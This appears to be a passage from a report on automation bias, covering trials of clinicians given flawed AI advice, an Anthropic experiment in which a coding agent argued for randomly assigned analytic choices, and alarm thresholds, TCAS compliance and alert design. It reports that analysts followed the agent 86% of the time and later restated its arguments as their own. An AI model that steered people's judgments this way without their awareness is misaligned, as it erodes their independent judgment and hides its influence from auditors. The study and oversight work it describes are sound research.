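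Three reviewers, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the doctors' reasoning on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next steps. Doctors given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

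Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If doctors in the second group did as well as the others on the three cases without errors, they got about 62% of the three flawed cases right, a fall of nearly 29 points. That estimate is rough, because a doctor who spots one error may also start to doubt good advice.

### Is it automation bias?

In a reply to Qazi's trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that the effect is ordinary misinformation. The trial's design allows that reading because it varied whether the advice was right but not where it came from. Doctors might have reasoned just as badly after reading the same false argument in a referral letter from a colleague. The trial also had no group without advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm of the wrong recommendations with the missing benefit of the right ones.

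However, the doctors could have checked the recommendation against the case notes and other references in front of them. A falsified laboratory result is different because the rest of the file may not reveal it. Accepting the recommendation without checking it would fit the usual definition of automation bias, even if the doctors would have trusted a colleague's letter in the same way. The scores don't show which doctors checked, but a log of which references each doctor opened, and for how long, would be better evidence.

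Part of the dispute is over what counts as automation bias. The weak claim is that people do worse when a machine gives them wrong advice or none than they would without the machine. The strong claim is that they also give a machine's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's comparison with unaided students supports the weak claim for errors of omission. Testing the strong claim requires an experiment in which one group reads wrong advice attributed to a machine and another reads the same advice attributed to a colleague. The trials by Dratsch and Qazi did not include this comparison.

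A hospital that only wants fewer wrong diagnoses can act on the weak claim, but the strong claim matters for choosing a remedy. If people are persuaded because the advice comes from a machine, changing how staff regard the machine should help. If any confident, well-written argument would persuade them as much, staff need a faster way to check arguments, and a lecture on the limits of AI will probably do little.

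### An aid that gets worse

The advice in these trials was of fairly constant quality. At work, an aid can fail after working well for months, and the person supervising it is supposed to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made an AI's performance deteriorate during the session. They report on 48 physicians, though 18 of these were final-year medical students.

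Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that 90% were right in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last block they also paired each sound with the visual trace of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the sound. The others classified the sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

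Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that gave an answer before seeing the advice, the accuracy of that first answer showed no significant decline, so the drop came from the advice rather than from harder sounds. Every answer from the AI in the last block was wrong and there were only two options, so every mistake a participant made there was an agreement with wrong advice. Participants therefore followed wrong advice 42% of the time in that block.

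Few participants realised that the system had become less reliable. After the session, six of the 48 mentioned this unprompted, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who answered first also lost confidence in their own initial answers, although those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system blamed themselves.

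In the first block, the same participants made the opposite mistake and rejected correct advice. The AI was right on nine sounds out of ten, but the participants were right on only about eight. Following wrong advice can account for at most ten percentage points of their 19% error rate, so they must have rejected correct advice on at least one sound in twelve. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for human oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block and worse than unaided people in the later blocks.

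The system's accuracy fell much faster and further than it would in most real declines, and participants heard only a recording, with no patient or other readings. A slower decline might be harder to notice, while a real patient would offer more clues. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. Still, a hospital shouldn't count on individual doctors to detect a failing system. Hospital staff or the supplier can plot its accuracy each week on cases with confirmed diagnoses, which would reveal trends that individual doctors see too few cases to notice.

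### Deference when no answer is wrong

Many professional choices have no agreed correct answer, so researchers cannot sort them into four outcomes. Economists, for example, can argue for years over which of two statistical methods suits a problem. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (October 2026), reported an experiment on such choices at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Fifty analysts trained in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, were asked to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, and at the end had to recommend expanding or closing the programme.

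The analysis involved four choices, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. Analysts could measure output per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare levels between farms, with adjustments, or compare changes over time. They could assess all member farms or only enrolled ones, and could weight farms equally or by production. Both options were defensible in each case. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts did not know this. The agent was instructed to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

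The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Switching the agent's preference from one option to the other raised the chance that an analyst chose the newly preferred option from about 14% to 86%, an increase of 72 percentage points.

The 86% measures deference, not error. Both options were sound, so an analyst who followed the agent all four times made no mistake. An analyst with no preference might sensibly take a suggestion, but that doesn't explain the switches reported in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial. When analysts had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed with them.

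The preferences assigned by coin flip also affected the conclusion. The agent's stated preference about expanding or closing the programme had a smaller effect, 17 points, which could be chance (p = 0.069). But in an exploratory analysis, the assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one, so choosing the measure and the method decides much of the result.

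Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, some almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. An auditor would therefore have learned little about the analysts' reliance on AI by interviewing them.

A few analysts worked without AI and did worse. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of the analyses without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with the agent. The group without AI was too small for precise figures, but the gap is large. Banning the agent to protect analysts' independence could therefore result in more flawed analyses.

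The trial used one invented task, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The agent was also instructed to favour one side, which agents normally are not. But agents do show preferences without such instructions. KIberblick reports that one made the same five choices in 91% of runs. The coin flip is the most useful part of the trial for an auditor to copy. In a training exercise, a team can randomly give half its members an aid that favours one defensible option and half an aid that favours the other, then compare their choices without needing an answer key.

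### Judging a remedy

Any remedy for automation bias has to be judged by its effect on how often people follow right advice as well as wrong advice. Suppose an aid is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A new procedure cuts the rate of following wrong advice from 40% to 20%, which prevents 20 errors. But it also makes people more hesitant in general, so the rate of following right advice falls from 95% to 92%, which adds 27 errors. The final decisions then contain seven more errors than before. The procedure would be worthwhile only if the average error of commission (following wrong advice) did more than 1.35 times as much harm as the average rejection of right advice (27 ÷ 20).

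#### Deciding first

The best-known remedy for automation bias is probably to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the advice. Psychologists call such devices cognitive forcing because they make people think about the evidence. The reasoning is that people anchor on an early suggestion, adjusting away from it too little and looking for evidence that supports it.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of presenting AI advice with 199 people on a nutrition task. In one, people made a decision before seeing the advice and could then change it. In another, they had to wait for the advice to appear, and in the third, they had to ask for it. As a group, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with designs that showed the AI's advice with an explanation. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so a buyer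 who goes by user satisfaction may choose a design that reduces it less.

In the heart-sound trial, deciding before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last block, participants who classified the sound first ended up with 52% correct, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Individual scores varied a lot, and each group had only 24 people. Calculated from the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 2 points in favour of deciding first to 27 points against it. The trial is therefore evidence against relying on the method, though it doesn't establish that deciding first does harm.

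The two experiments differ in task, comparison group and kind of participant, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Plausibly, people keep an answer they have written down only if they trust it. A heart sound is weak evidence, and most of the participants had little or no experience. People may hold on to a first answer better when they can point to something definite, such as a number in a table.

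Even if deciding first doesn't reduce bias, it leaves a record from which an auditor can count negative consultations, and it may help people keep their skills. But it adds time to every case, so a unit short of time might ask for a first judgement on one case in ten, chosen at random.

#### Changing the order and the argument

A milder measure is to show people the evidence before the advice, without making them write anything down. In 77% of the decisions in the Anthropic trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a position. Many analysts probably had no view yet, so the agent's was the first they considered. But later advice seems able to persuade people too, given the 60% who switched after taking a side, so showing the evidence first is unlikely to be enough.

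It may matter more that the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents present the best case for each option or ask for the user's view first. That is sensible when both methods are defensible, but when one answer is wrong, an equally polished case for each side could make the wrong one more attractive.

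*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which explanations of the AI's answer sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A hospital that wants explanations should therefore prefer ones a doctor can verify, such as a link to the laboratory value behind a claim.

#### Training and experience

The doctors in Qazi's trial had 20 hours of training and still did worse with flawed advice. Because every doctor had the training, the trial can't show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough to prevent the worse performance.

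Comparisons between groups of people are hard to interpret. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the estimated rate of following wrong advice on easy tasks was 8.3% for West Point cadets and 18.2% for the public. The difference may come from the academy's training, its selection of students, or the effort that cadets put into a military task. Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, although the most experienced still got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. Experience made no difference in the heart-sound trial. According to IT之家, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably protect the analysts in Anthropic's trial either.

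One reading is that experience helps when it gives someone a firm answer of their own, as when a senior radiologist recognises a suspicious mass at sight. Even very experienced people can't identify the correct choice between two defensible statistical methods, because no single correct choice exists.

#### Nudges

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026) reports a trial of two small additions to the screen. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, the average rating that three language models from different families had given the recommendation, shown as a number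 with a traffic-light colour.

The physicians with the additions scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain for something that takes seconds to read, though the true gain could be very small. The trial tested both additions together, so it is unclear which of them worked.

Other evidence points to the traffic light. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study in which 272 participants were shown an AI's performance in one of five ways. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions. Showing its results on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. In the heart-sound trial, too, the stated accuracy of 96% gave no protection and may have made matters worse. People need to know whether to trust the AI on the present case, and its average accuracy only helps them judge how much to trust it in general.

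The traffic light is itself machine advice and can also be wrong. If the rating models make the same mistake as the recommending model, the light will be green on a wrong answer and may remove the physician's remaining doubt. The trial can't show how often that would happen, because people wrote the errors. Language models trained on similar text may be better at spotting planted errors than errors they would have made themselves. Before installing such a light, a hospital should test it on mistakes the recommending model actually makes and count how many get a green light.

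#### Practice with known failures

Bengio and colleagues list accurate expectations of a system's performance as one possible remedy for automation bias. People may form these expectations better by experiencing the system's failures than by reading about them. Participants in Wang's study made better decisions but did not report understanding the system any better, and Wang concludes that people learn how much to trust a system more through exposure than through explanation.

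In an experiment with conventional automation, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid failing during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. The study was small, and more checking doesn't guarantee fewer errors.

A practice session must include the system's actual mistakes, sorted by type, so that staff learn where it fails. A radiology department might find that its aid misses small bleeds near the skull and mistakes old calcium for fresh blood. Trainees judge each case and are told the right answer immediately. Most of the advice in the session should be right, or they will learn to distrust all of it. The department can measure how often staff follow wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, using new cases before the training,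 just after it and some months later, because the effect may fade. It must also replace the examples whenever the supplier updates the model, since the new version may fail on different cases.

### When a wrong answer moves up a chain

In most organisations, the person who accepts a wrong answer is not the last to handle it. In a 2026 case, an AI wrote a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, and people passed it up the chain. A longer chain gives more chances to catch such a mistake only if the levels check independently.

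Suppose three people review a report in turn, and each would catch a given error 60% of the time when working from the evidence. The error gets past all three in 6% of cases (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). Now suppose the second and third reviewers see the first one's approval, assume the checking has been done, and catch the error only 10% of the time. Three people still approve the report, but the error gets through in 32% of cases (0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9), five times as often.

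Later reviewers may not know that a machine was involved. If analysts repeat an agent's argument without mentioning the agent, as most did in Anthropic's trial, a superior reads what looks like a person's considered view. When two teams use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence, even though it seems to confirm the conclusion.

Each factual claim in a report should carry a note saying whether it came from a person's observation, a sensor, or a model's summary. At least one reviewer should start from the raw material, such as ship-tracking data or a satellite image, and write down a conclusion before reading the report's. An auditor can test the whole reporting chain in an exercise by planting an error at the first step and seeing how far it gets.

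## Why correct warnings are ignored, and where to set the alarm threshold

Airline pilots can follow a TCAS resolution advisory without anyone's consent, and normally they must. Cockpits are therefore a good place to see how often people fail to act on correct advice even when they have the authority to do so.

### What pilots do with resolution advisories

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, a study for EUROCONTROL, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar recordings covering more than nine million flight hours in western and central Europe. TCAS is conventional automation, not AI. An aircraft's transponder reports each TCAS advisory to ground radar, so the researchers could compare the instruction with what the aircraft did next. They looked at 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, because pilots might have had no chance to respond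 to shorter ones.

Eight seconds after the advisory, 38% of the aircraft had the required vertical speed and 34% were moving in the opposite direction. In *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA) called the trend alarming.

The 34% comes mostly from the scoring. Nine in ten of the "opposite" cases were "level off" advisories, which tell a pilot to stop climbing or descending. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute, a roughly typical rate, when the advisory comes. TCAS's designers assume that the pilot takes five seconds to react and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of gravity. A pilot who does this is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute after the eight seconds, and strict scoring can count this as moving the opposite way.

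Michalski and Drozdowski later added a second method, which allows for reaction time and acceleration. It counts a response as opposite only if the vertical speed changed in the wrong direction.

| Eight seconds after the advisory | Strict scoring | Scoring that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 4% |

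They think the strict method may over-count opposite responses, and IATA, the airlines' trade association, calls the second method the recommended one. So the claim that a third of pilots fly the opposite way is probably wrong. But many pilots do respond late or weakly. Under either method, pilots complied with at most about a third of "climb" and "descend" advisories. By the second method, 35 of the 148 aircraft told to climb had not responded at all after eight seconds. Four seconds later the advisory was still active for 22 of those 35, and none of the 22 had begun to climb.

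Radar data limit the precision of these results. The tracking system updated every four seconds and the advisory messages carried no time stamp, so "eight seconds" may mean up to eleven. The software also estimates altitude and vertical speed, with some smoothing. Messages for one type of advisory did not include the required speed, so the researchers could not score those 144 cases. Flight recorder data would be better, but airlines seldom share them.

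EUROCONTROL is also cautious about what the results mean for safety. In close encounters where the pilot followed a "descend" advisory, the aircraft passed 407 feet apart vertically on average, compared with 60 feet where the pilot was moving the opposite way. The first average comes from four encounters and the second from two. For "level off" advisories, a late response often made no visible difference because the aircraft were due to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway.

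*TCAS RA Survey* summarises an earlier EUROCONTROL survey of why pilots did not follow advisories, which the radar study did not examine. The survey received 3,800 voluntary responses from pilots in 90 countries. In 45% of the cases where a pilot had not followed an advisory, the reason was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In another 15% the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was close to the ground. The pilots' answers implied that they had not followed about 11% of advisories, far fewer than the radar data suggest. Some pilots probably counted a slow or weak response as compliance.

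Pilots also have little chance to learn from experience that advisories matter. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an article on the first edition of the study, reports one advisory per 6,567 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years. Two thirds were "level off" advisories. TCAS can issue these even when controllers have separated the aircraft correctly, because it calculates from present speeds and does not account for a pilot's intention to stop climbing. The only advisory a pilot gets in eight years may well be unnecessary.

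Training has to teach what people don't learn from experience. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) recommends giving pilots unexpected advisories in the simulator and using flight recordings to show crews how they responded to real ones.

### Why most alarms are false

Hospital staff have the opposite problem, since they hear alarms all day. On the hypothetical ward from the audit example, software correctly flags 32 of the 40 patients who deteriorate over 2,000 patient-days. It also raises false alarms on 5% of the 1,960 patient-days when nobody deteriorates, which adds 98 alarms. Of the 130 alarms the nurses hear, 32 are true, so the positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are true) is about 25%.

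That may seem low for software that catches 80% of real cases and stays quiet on 95% of uneventful days. The cause is the rarity of the event. If s is the share of real cases the software catches, f is the share of uneventful days on which it raises a false alarm, and r is the share of days with a real event, then

positive predictive value = (s × r) ÷ (s × r + f × (1 − r)).

The same software gives very different results as r changes:

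| Share of 2,000 patient-days with a deterioration | True alarms | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 320 | 80 | 80% |
| 2% | 32 | 98 | 25% |
| 0.2% | 3 | 100 | 3% |

For half the alarms to be true at a rate of 2%, the supplier would have to cut false alarms from 5% of uneventful days to 1.6% without missing any more patients.

A buyer therefore can't judge how often alarms will be correct from a supplier's accuracy figures alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites pooled results for AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The AI catches 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of scans without one. Assuming that 15% of the scans doctors order for a suspected clot show one, 53% of the AI's flags will be true. Clots also turn up unexpectedly in about 1% to 3% of all chest scans. If a hospital ran the same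 software on every chest scan and 2% showed a clot, only 11% of the flags would be true, assuming unchanged accuracy.

### The action threshold

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth answering. Let p be the chance that the alarm is true, F the cost of answering a false alarm, and M the harm that comes from ignoring a true one. Answering costs (1 − p) × F on average, and ignoring costs p × M. Answering is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M, which rearranges to

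p > F ÷ (F + M).

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) uses the same rule, written as odds, to model how a radiologist decides whether to recommend treatment.

Suppose the hospital considers a missed patient nine times as bad as a needless response. With F = 1 and M = 9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10%. The ward's alarms are true 25% of the time, so the hospital wants nurses to answer them. Answering all 130 results in a loss of 98 units, compared with 288 (32 × 9) for ignoring them.

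Suppose a nurse expects as much personal trouble from calling a doctor for nothing as from missing a patient. The threshold is then 50%, and the nurse does better to ignore the alarm. Answering all 130 alarms would bring the nurse 98 units of trouble, while ignoring them all would bring 32. The nurse and the hospital can therefore disagree on whether to respond even when they agree on how often the alarm is right.

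Training on how the software works won't settle that disagreement. The hospital has to change the consequences for the nurse until a missed patient is more than about three times as bad for the nurse as a needless call (98 ÷ 32). It could make the consequences of misses worse or those of needless calls milder. The second is usually better, because a quick, blame-free way to ask for a second look also saves the hospital some of the expense of false alarms.

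M should include only the harm that answering a warning would prevent. If treatment comes too late to help in half of all cases, M falls from 9 to 4.5 and the hospital's threshold rises from 10% to 18%. Faster treatment would lower the threshold, so weaker warnings would be worth answering.

### Alarm fatigue

People who hear many alarms that need no action respond to alarms more slowly and less often, which researchers call alarm fatigue. The classic evidence comes from conventional hospital monitors. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days in intensive care units with 77 beds. There were 187 audible alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 arrhythmia alarms by hand and found that 89% were false.

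Doctors also dismiss most warnings from prescribing software about drug interactions and doses. In the studies reviewed in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006), clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. An override rate doesn't show how many of the dismissed alerts were correct.

People often answer unreliable alarms about as often as the alarms are true, a habit called probability matching. Most participants did this in an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995). A nurse who did it on the ward would answer one alarm in four. If the alarms all look alike, that is a poor strategy for anyone, because either all of them are above the threshold or none are. The nurse would catch 8 of the 32 flagged patients, at a cost to the hospital of about 240 units instead of 98. By the nurse's own equal costs, answering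 a quarter of the alarms is also worse than answering none. Answering only some makes sense if the nurse has information that separates the alarms likely to be true from the rest.

### Distrust after a mistake

Some people reject a machine's advice even when the machine is right more often than they are. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and to choose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. They forgave a human forecaster's mistakes more readily than the model's.

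Doctors can come to use an imperfect AI more the longer they have it, which the explanation above does not account for. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues tracked 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in a large American health system that introduced clot-detection software from 2019. When the AI flagged a scan as showing a clot, radiologists rejected its finding 30% of the time in the first year and 12% by the second.

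The researchers say the fall could reflect learning or automation bias. They compared the AI with the radiologists' reports, not with an independent diagnosis, so they can't tell which. If this software was only as accurate as the pooled results above and 15% of scans showed a clot, 47 of every 100 flags were false. Radiologists who rejected 12 of every 100 flags would then have accepted at least 35 false ones. If the software was much more accurate, 12 rejections could be about right.

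Individual radiologists also varied widely around the average. Some rejected half of the positive flags even after years of use, while others accepted nearly all of them. The software recorded how often each radiologist hovered the cursor over an alert, a rough sign of attention. Radiologists who hovered over about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of positive flags, while those who hovered over 8% and those who hovered over 45% both agreed with 81%. Some radiologists seem to have disagreed because they barely looked at the alerts, and others because they examined them closely. An auditor would need to treat these two groups differently, even though their override rates are the same.

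### Experts who give AI too little weight

Under-reliance can also occur in people who think well of the machine. Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with and without the predictions of an AI image classifier. Five experienced chest specialists set the standard for correct answers. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, who could have improved by copying it. Yet on average, seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

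When the radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions, so they were not ignoring the AI. Only 16% of those who answered a survey afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate, so an auditor who asked them whether they trusted it would have found little wrong.

The problem lay in how they combined two sources of evidence. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, a radiologist who has both an opinion and an AI prediction arrives at

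final odds = (odds from own reading)^d × (strength of the AI's evidence)^b,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the AI's output would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Someone who weighs both correctly has b and d equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when b is smaller than d, and automation bias when it is larger. The radiologists showed neglect.

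In a hypothetical case, a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is eight times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The correct odds are then 2 to 1, a chance of 67%. If the radiologist uses b = 0.5, the AI's evidence multiplies the odds by only 2.8, which raises the estimate to 41%. A radiologist who acts only above 50% would miss the disease if it is present, despite having taken the AI's warning into account.

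The AI's predictions made radiologists' performance worse in some cases, especially when the predictions were uncertain. Underweighting alone would make the AI less useful but not harmful, because a radiologist who adjusts their assessment too little still adjusts it in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake, which is that radiologists counted some evidence twice. They treated the AI's prediction as entirely new information, although it was partly based on evidence they had already used from the same X-ray.

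In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (November 2026), Martin reanalysed the data to see which radiologists benefit from AI. Martin scored 15 findings as yes-or-no answers, whereas the main results of Agarwal and colleagues cover two broad findings. By this measure, AI reduced the error rate slightly, from 9.9% to 9.4%. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely also gained more. Each standard deviation of closer match added about half a percentage point, which is as large as the average gain.

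The result fits the idea that people discount advice because they overrate themselves. But it is only an association, and it was not statistically significant in several of Martin's checks on subsets of the data. A department could test the idea cheaply by having radiologists record their confidence, showing them how often they were right at each confidence level, and measuring whether they then use the AI better.

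This evidence can be reconciled with the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong AI suggestions badly misled radiologists. People can give advice too little weight on average and still follow it too often when it is wrong, because the average measures how far advice moves them, not whether they can tell good advice from bad.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

A person can reasonably ignore an alarm when the chance that it is true, given everything else they can see, is below the action threshold. Knowing which observations should lower that chance is difficult, but a useful test is whether the person would expect to see the same thing if the alarm were true. The vapour bubble at Marshall was not a good reason to doubt the alarm, because a real leak would have produced one too.

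Seeing the other aircraft often fails the same test, because a pilot with traffic in sight would probably see it whether or not a collision was coming. The aircraft in sight also may not be the one that triggered the advisory. In the survey, EUROCONTROL's analysts did not accept a sighting as a reason for not following an advisory. They judged that about 38% of the failures to follow one might have been legitimate, including cases where terrain or another warning took priority, the advisory ended too soon, or the advisory was false.

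The threshold for obeying a resolution advisory is also extremely low. An unnecessary manoeuvre changes altitude by a few hundred feet and causes some disruption for controllers, while a collision could kill everyone on two aircraft. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary manoeuvre, the pilot should obey whenever the chance that the advisory is needed exceeds about 0.001%. Ignoring a "level off" advisory can therefore be a mistake even if most of them are unnecessary. IFALPA and IFATCA add that a pilot who decides against an advisory for any reason must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

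When there is time, a quick check is often better than either a full response or none. Suppose a nurse can look in on a patient for a fifth of the cost of a full response, and the check rules out every false alarm but wrongly dismisses one true alarm in ten. Checking all 130 alarms costs 26 units, and missing about three patients costs another 29. The total of 55 is little more than half the 98 units it costs to respond fully every time. If the check delays treatment, the ward has to add the harm from the delay to this total.

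### Choosing the alarm threshold

A person uses the action threshold to decide when to answer an alarm. Most alarm software gives each patient a risk score, and the hospital also has to choose the score at which the alarm sounds. The table shows three possible settings for the ward, with a false alarm weighted 1 and a missed patient 9. The middle row is the current setting.

| Alarm sounds for scores that are | True alarms | False alarms | Patients missed | Share of alarms that are true | Chance that an alarm added at this step is true | Total cost |
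|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 18 | 12 | 22 | 60% | 60% | 210 |
| High or very high | 32 | 98 | 8 | 25% | 14% | 170 |
| Medium or above | 36 | 214 | 4 | 14% | 3% | 250 |

The current setting is the best choice. The lowest setting adds 120 alarms, of which only four, or 3%, are true. That is below the hospital's 10% threshold, so the added alarms aren't worth having. Of all the alarms at the lowest setting, 14% are true, but this figure is misleading because most of those true alarms come from patients with higher scores.

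The totals assume that nurses answer every alarm. If nurses respond only when an alarm is at least 50% likely to be true, they will ignore alarms at the current setting, where 25% are true. All 40 patients will then be missed, at a cost of 360 units. At the highest setting, 60% of alarms are true, so nurses answer them and the cost is 210. The current setting has a lower cost than the highest one only if nurses answer at least four in five of its alarms. A hospital that can't get them to do so should raise the threshold and accept that 22 patients will get no useful warning.

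A ward could choose its setting in these steps:

1. Define the response the alarm calls for, and estimate how many times worse a miss is than a needless response. Patients and nurses should have a say as well as managers, since they bear much of the cost.
2. Run the software silently on the ward's own patients, with no alarms sounding, and record who deteriorates. Figures from another hospital may come from patients with a different rate of deterioration.
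3. Group the results by risk score and work out the chance of deterioration in each group. Groups with only a few real cases give unreliable estimates and need more time.
4. Set the alarm to sound for every group whose chance exceeds F ÷ (F + M).
5. Repeat the calculation with higher and lower estimates of the cost of a miss. On this ward the current setting is best for any ratio between about 6 and 29, so nobody needs to settle whether the true figure is 9 or 15.
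6. Count the alarms each nurse would get per shift. The current setting gives the ward 1.3 alarms a day, but one person monitoring 20 such wards would get 26.
7. Turn the alarm on, and measure how often nurses answer true and false alarms. If they answer too few true ones, find out why before changing the setting.

The hospital should repeat the count on a fixed date and after any software update or change in the kind of patients on the ward. If twice as many patients deteriorate in winter, the share of the same software's alarms that are true will rise from 25% to 40%.

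Once staff act on alarms, counts of false alarms can be too high, a problem the silent trial avoids. When a nurse answers a true alarm and treats the patient in time, the patient may never deteriorate, and the record will show a false alarm. A hospital might mistake these successes for errors and raise the threshold. Reviewers can reduce the problem by checking what treatment followed each alarm and whether the patient probably needed it.

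Moving the threshold only trades missed patients against false alarms, but an organisation can also prevent some false alarms by avoiding the situations that trigger them. IATA and EUROCONTROL advise pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet before their assigned altitude, when it is safe and controllers have not told them otherwise. The collision-avoidance system TCAS is then less likely to predict a collision with an aircraft at the next level, so pilots get fewer unnecessary advisories, and the system still warns of real conflicts just as quickly.

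## Wording and displaying advice so that people can act on it

Even when an alarm is worth answering, the person who gets it may not know what to do. Suppose the software on the hypothetical ward sends this message to every nurse's phone at 02:10:

> WARNING: Bed 12. Deterioration risk HIGH (0.83).

A nurse reading it can't tell whether a colleague is already on the way, whether "high" calls for a quick look or a doctor, or how long the patient can wait. The score of 0.83 looks like an 83% chance, although only about a quarter of the ward's alarms are true. A usable message states who should act, what to do, by when, how sure the system is, and what may happen if nobody acts:

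> Nurse for bed 12: please check breathing rate and blood pressure by 02:25. The monitor shows breathing up from 16 to 26 a minute since midnight. About one in four of these alerts is a real deterioration. If this is one, waiting for the 06:00 round could put the patient in intensive care.

Before the hospital can send this alert, it has to give the software the current roster so that the alert can address one nurse. At LaGuardia, a firefighter heard "stop" without knowing whom it was for. The hospital should base the deadline on records of how fast patients got worse, and take the "one in four" figure from the silent trial. The warning about intensive care must also be accurate, because nurses will soon discount a threat attached to every alert.

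*Integrating critical information on flight deck displays* (Ververs, Dorneich and colleagues, 2002) lists six functions that an alerting system must support: detection, localization, categorization, prioritization, description and response. The message above omits prioritization, but a nurse who gets two alerts at once needs to know which patient to see first.

A pilot with a few seconds to avoid a collision doesn't have time to read four sentences. TCAS announces "Climb, climb", and the crew already know from training and regulations that the advisory is for them, that they should normally obey it and how fast to respond. When people have less time to act, an organisation has to teach them more of the message beforehand.

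### Showing the situation or recommending an action

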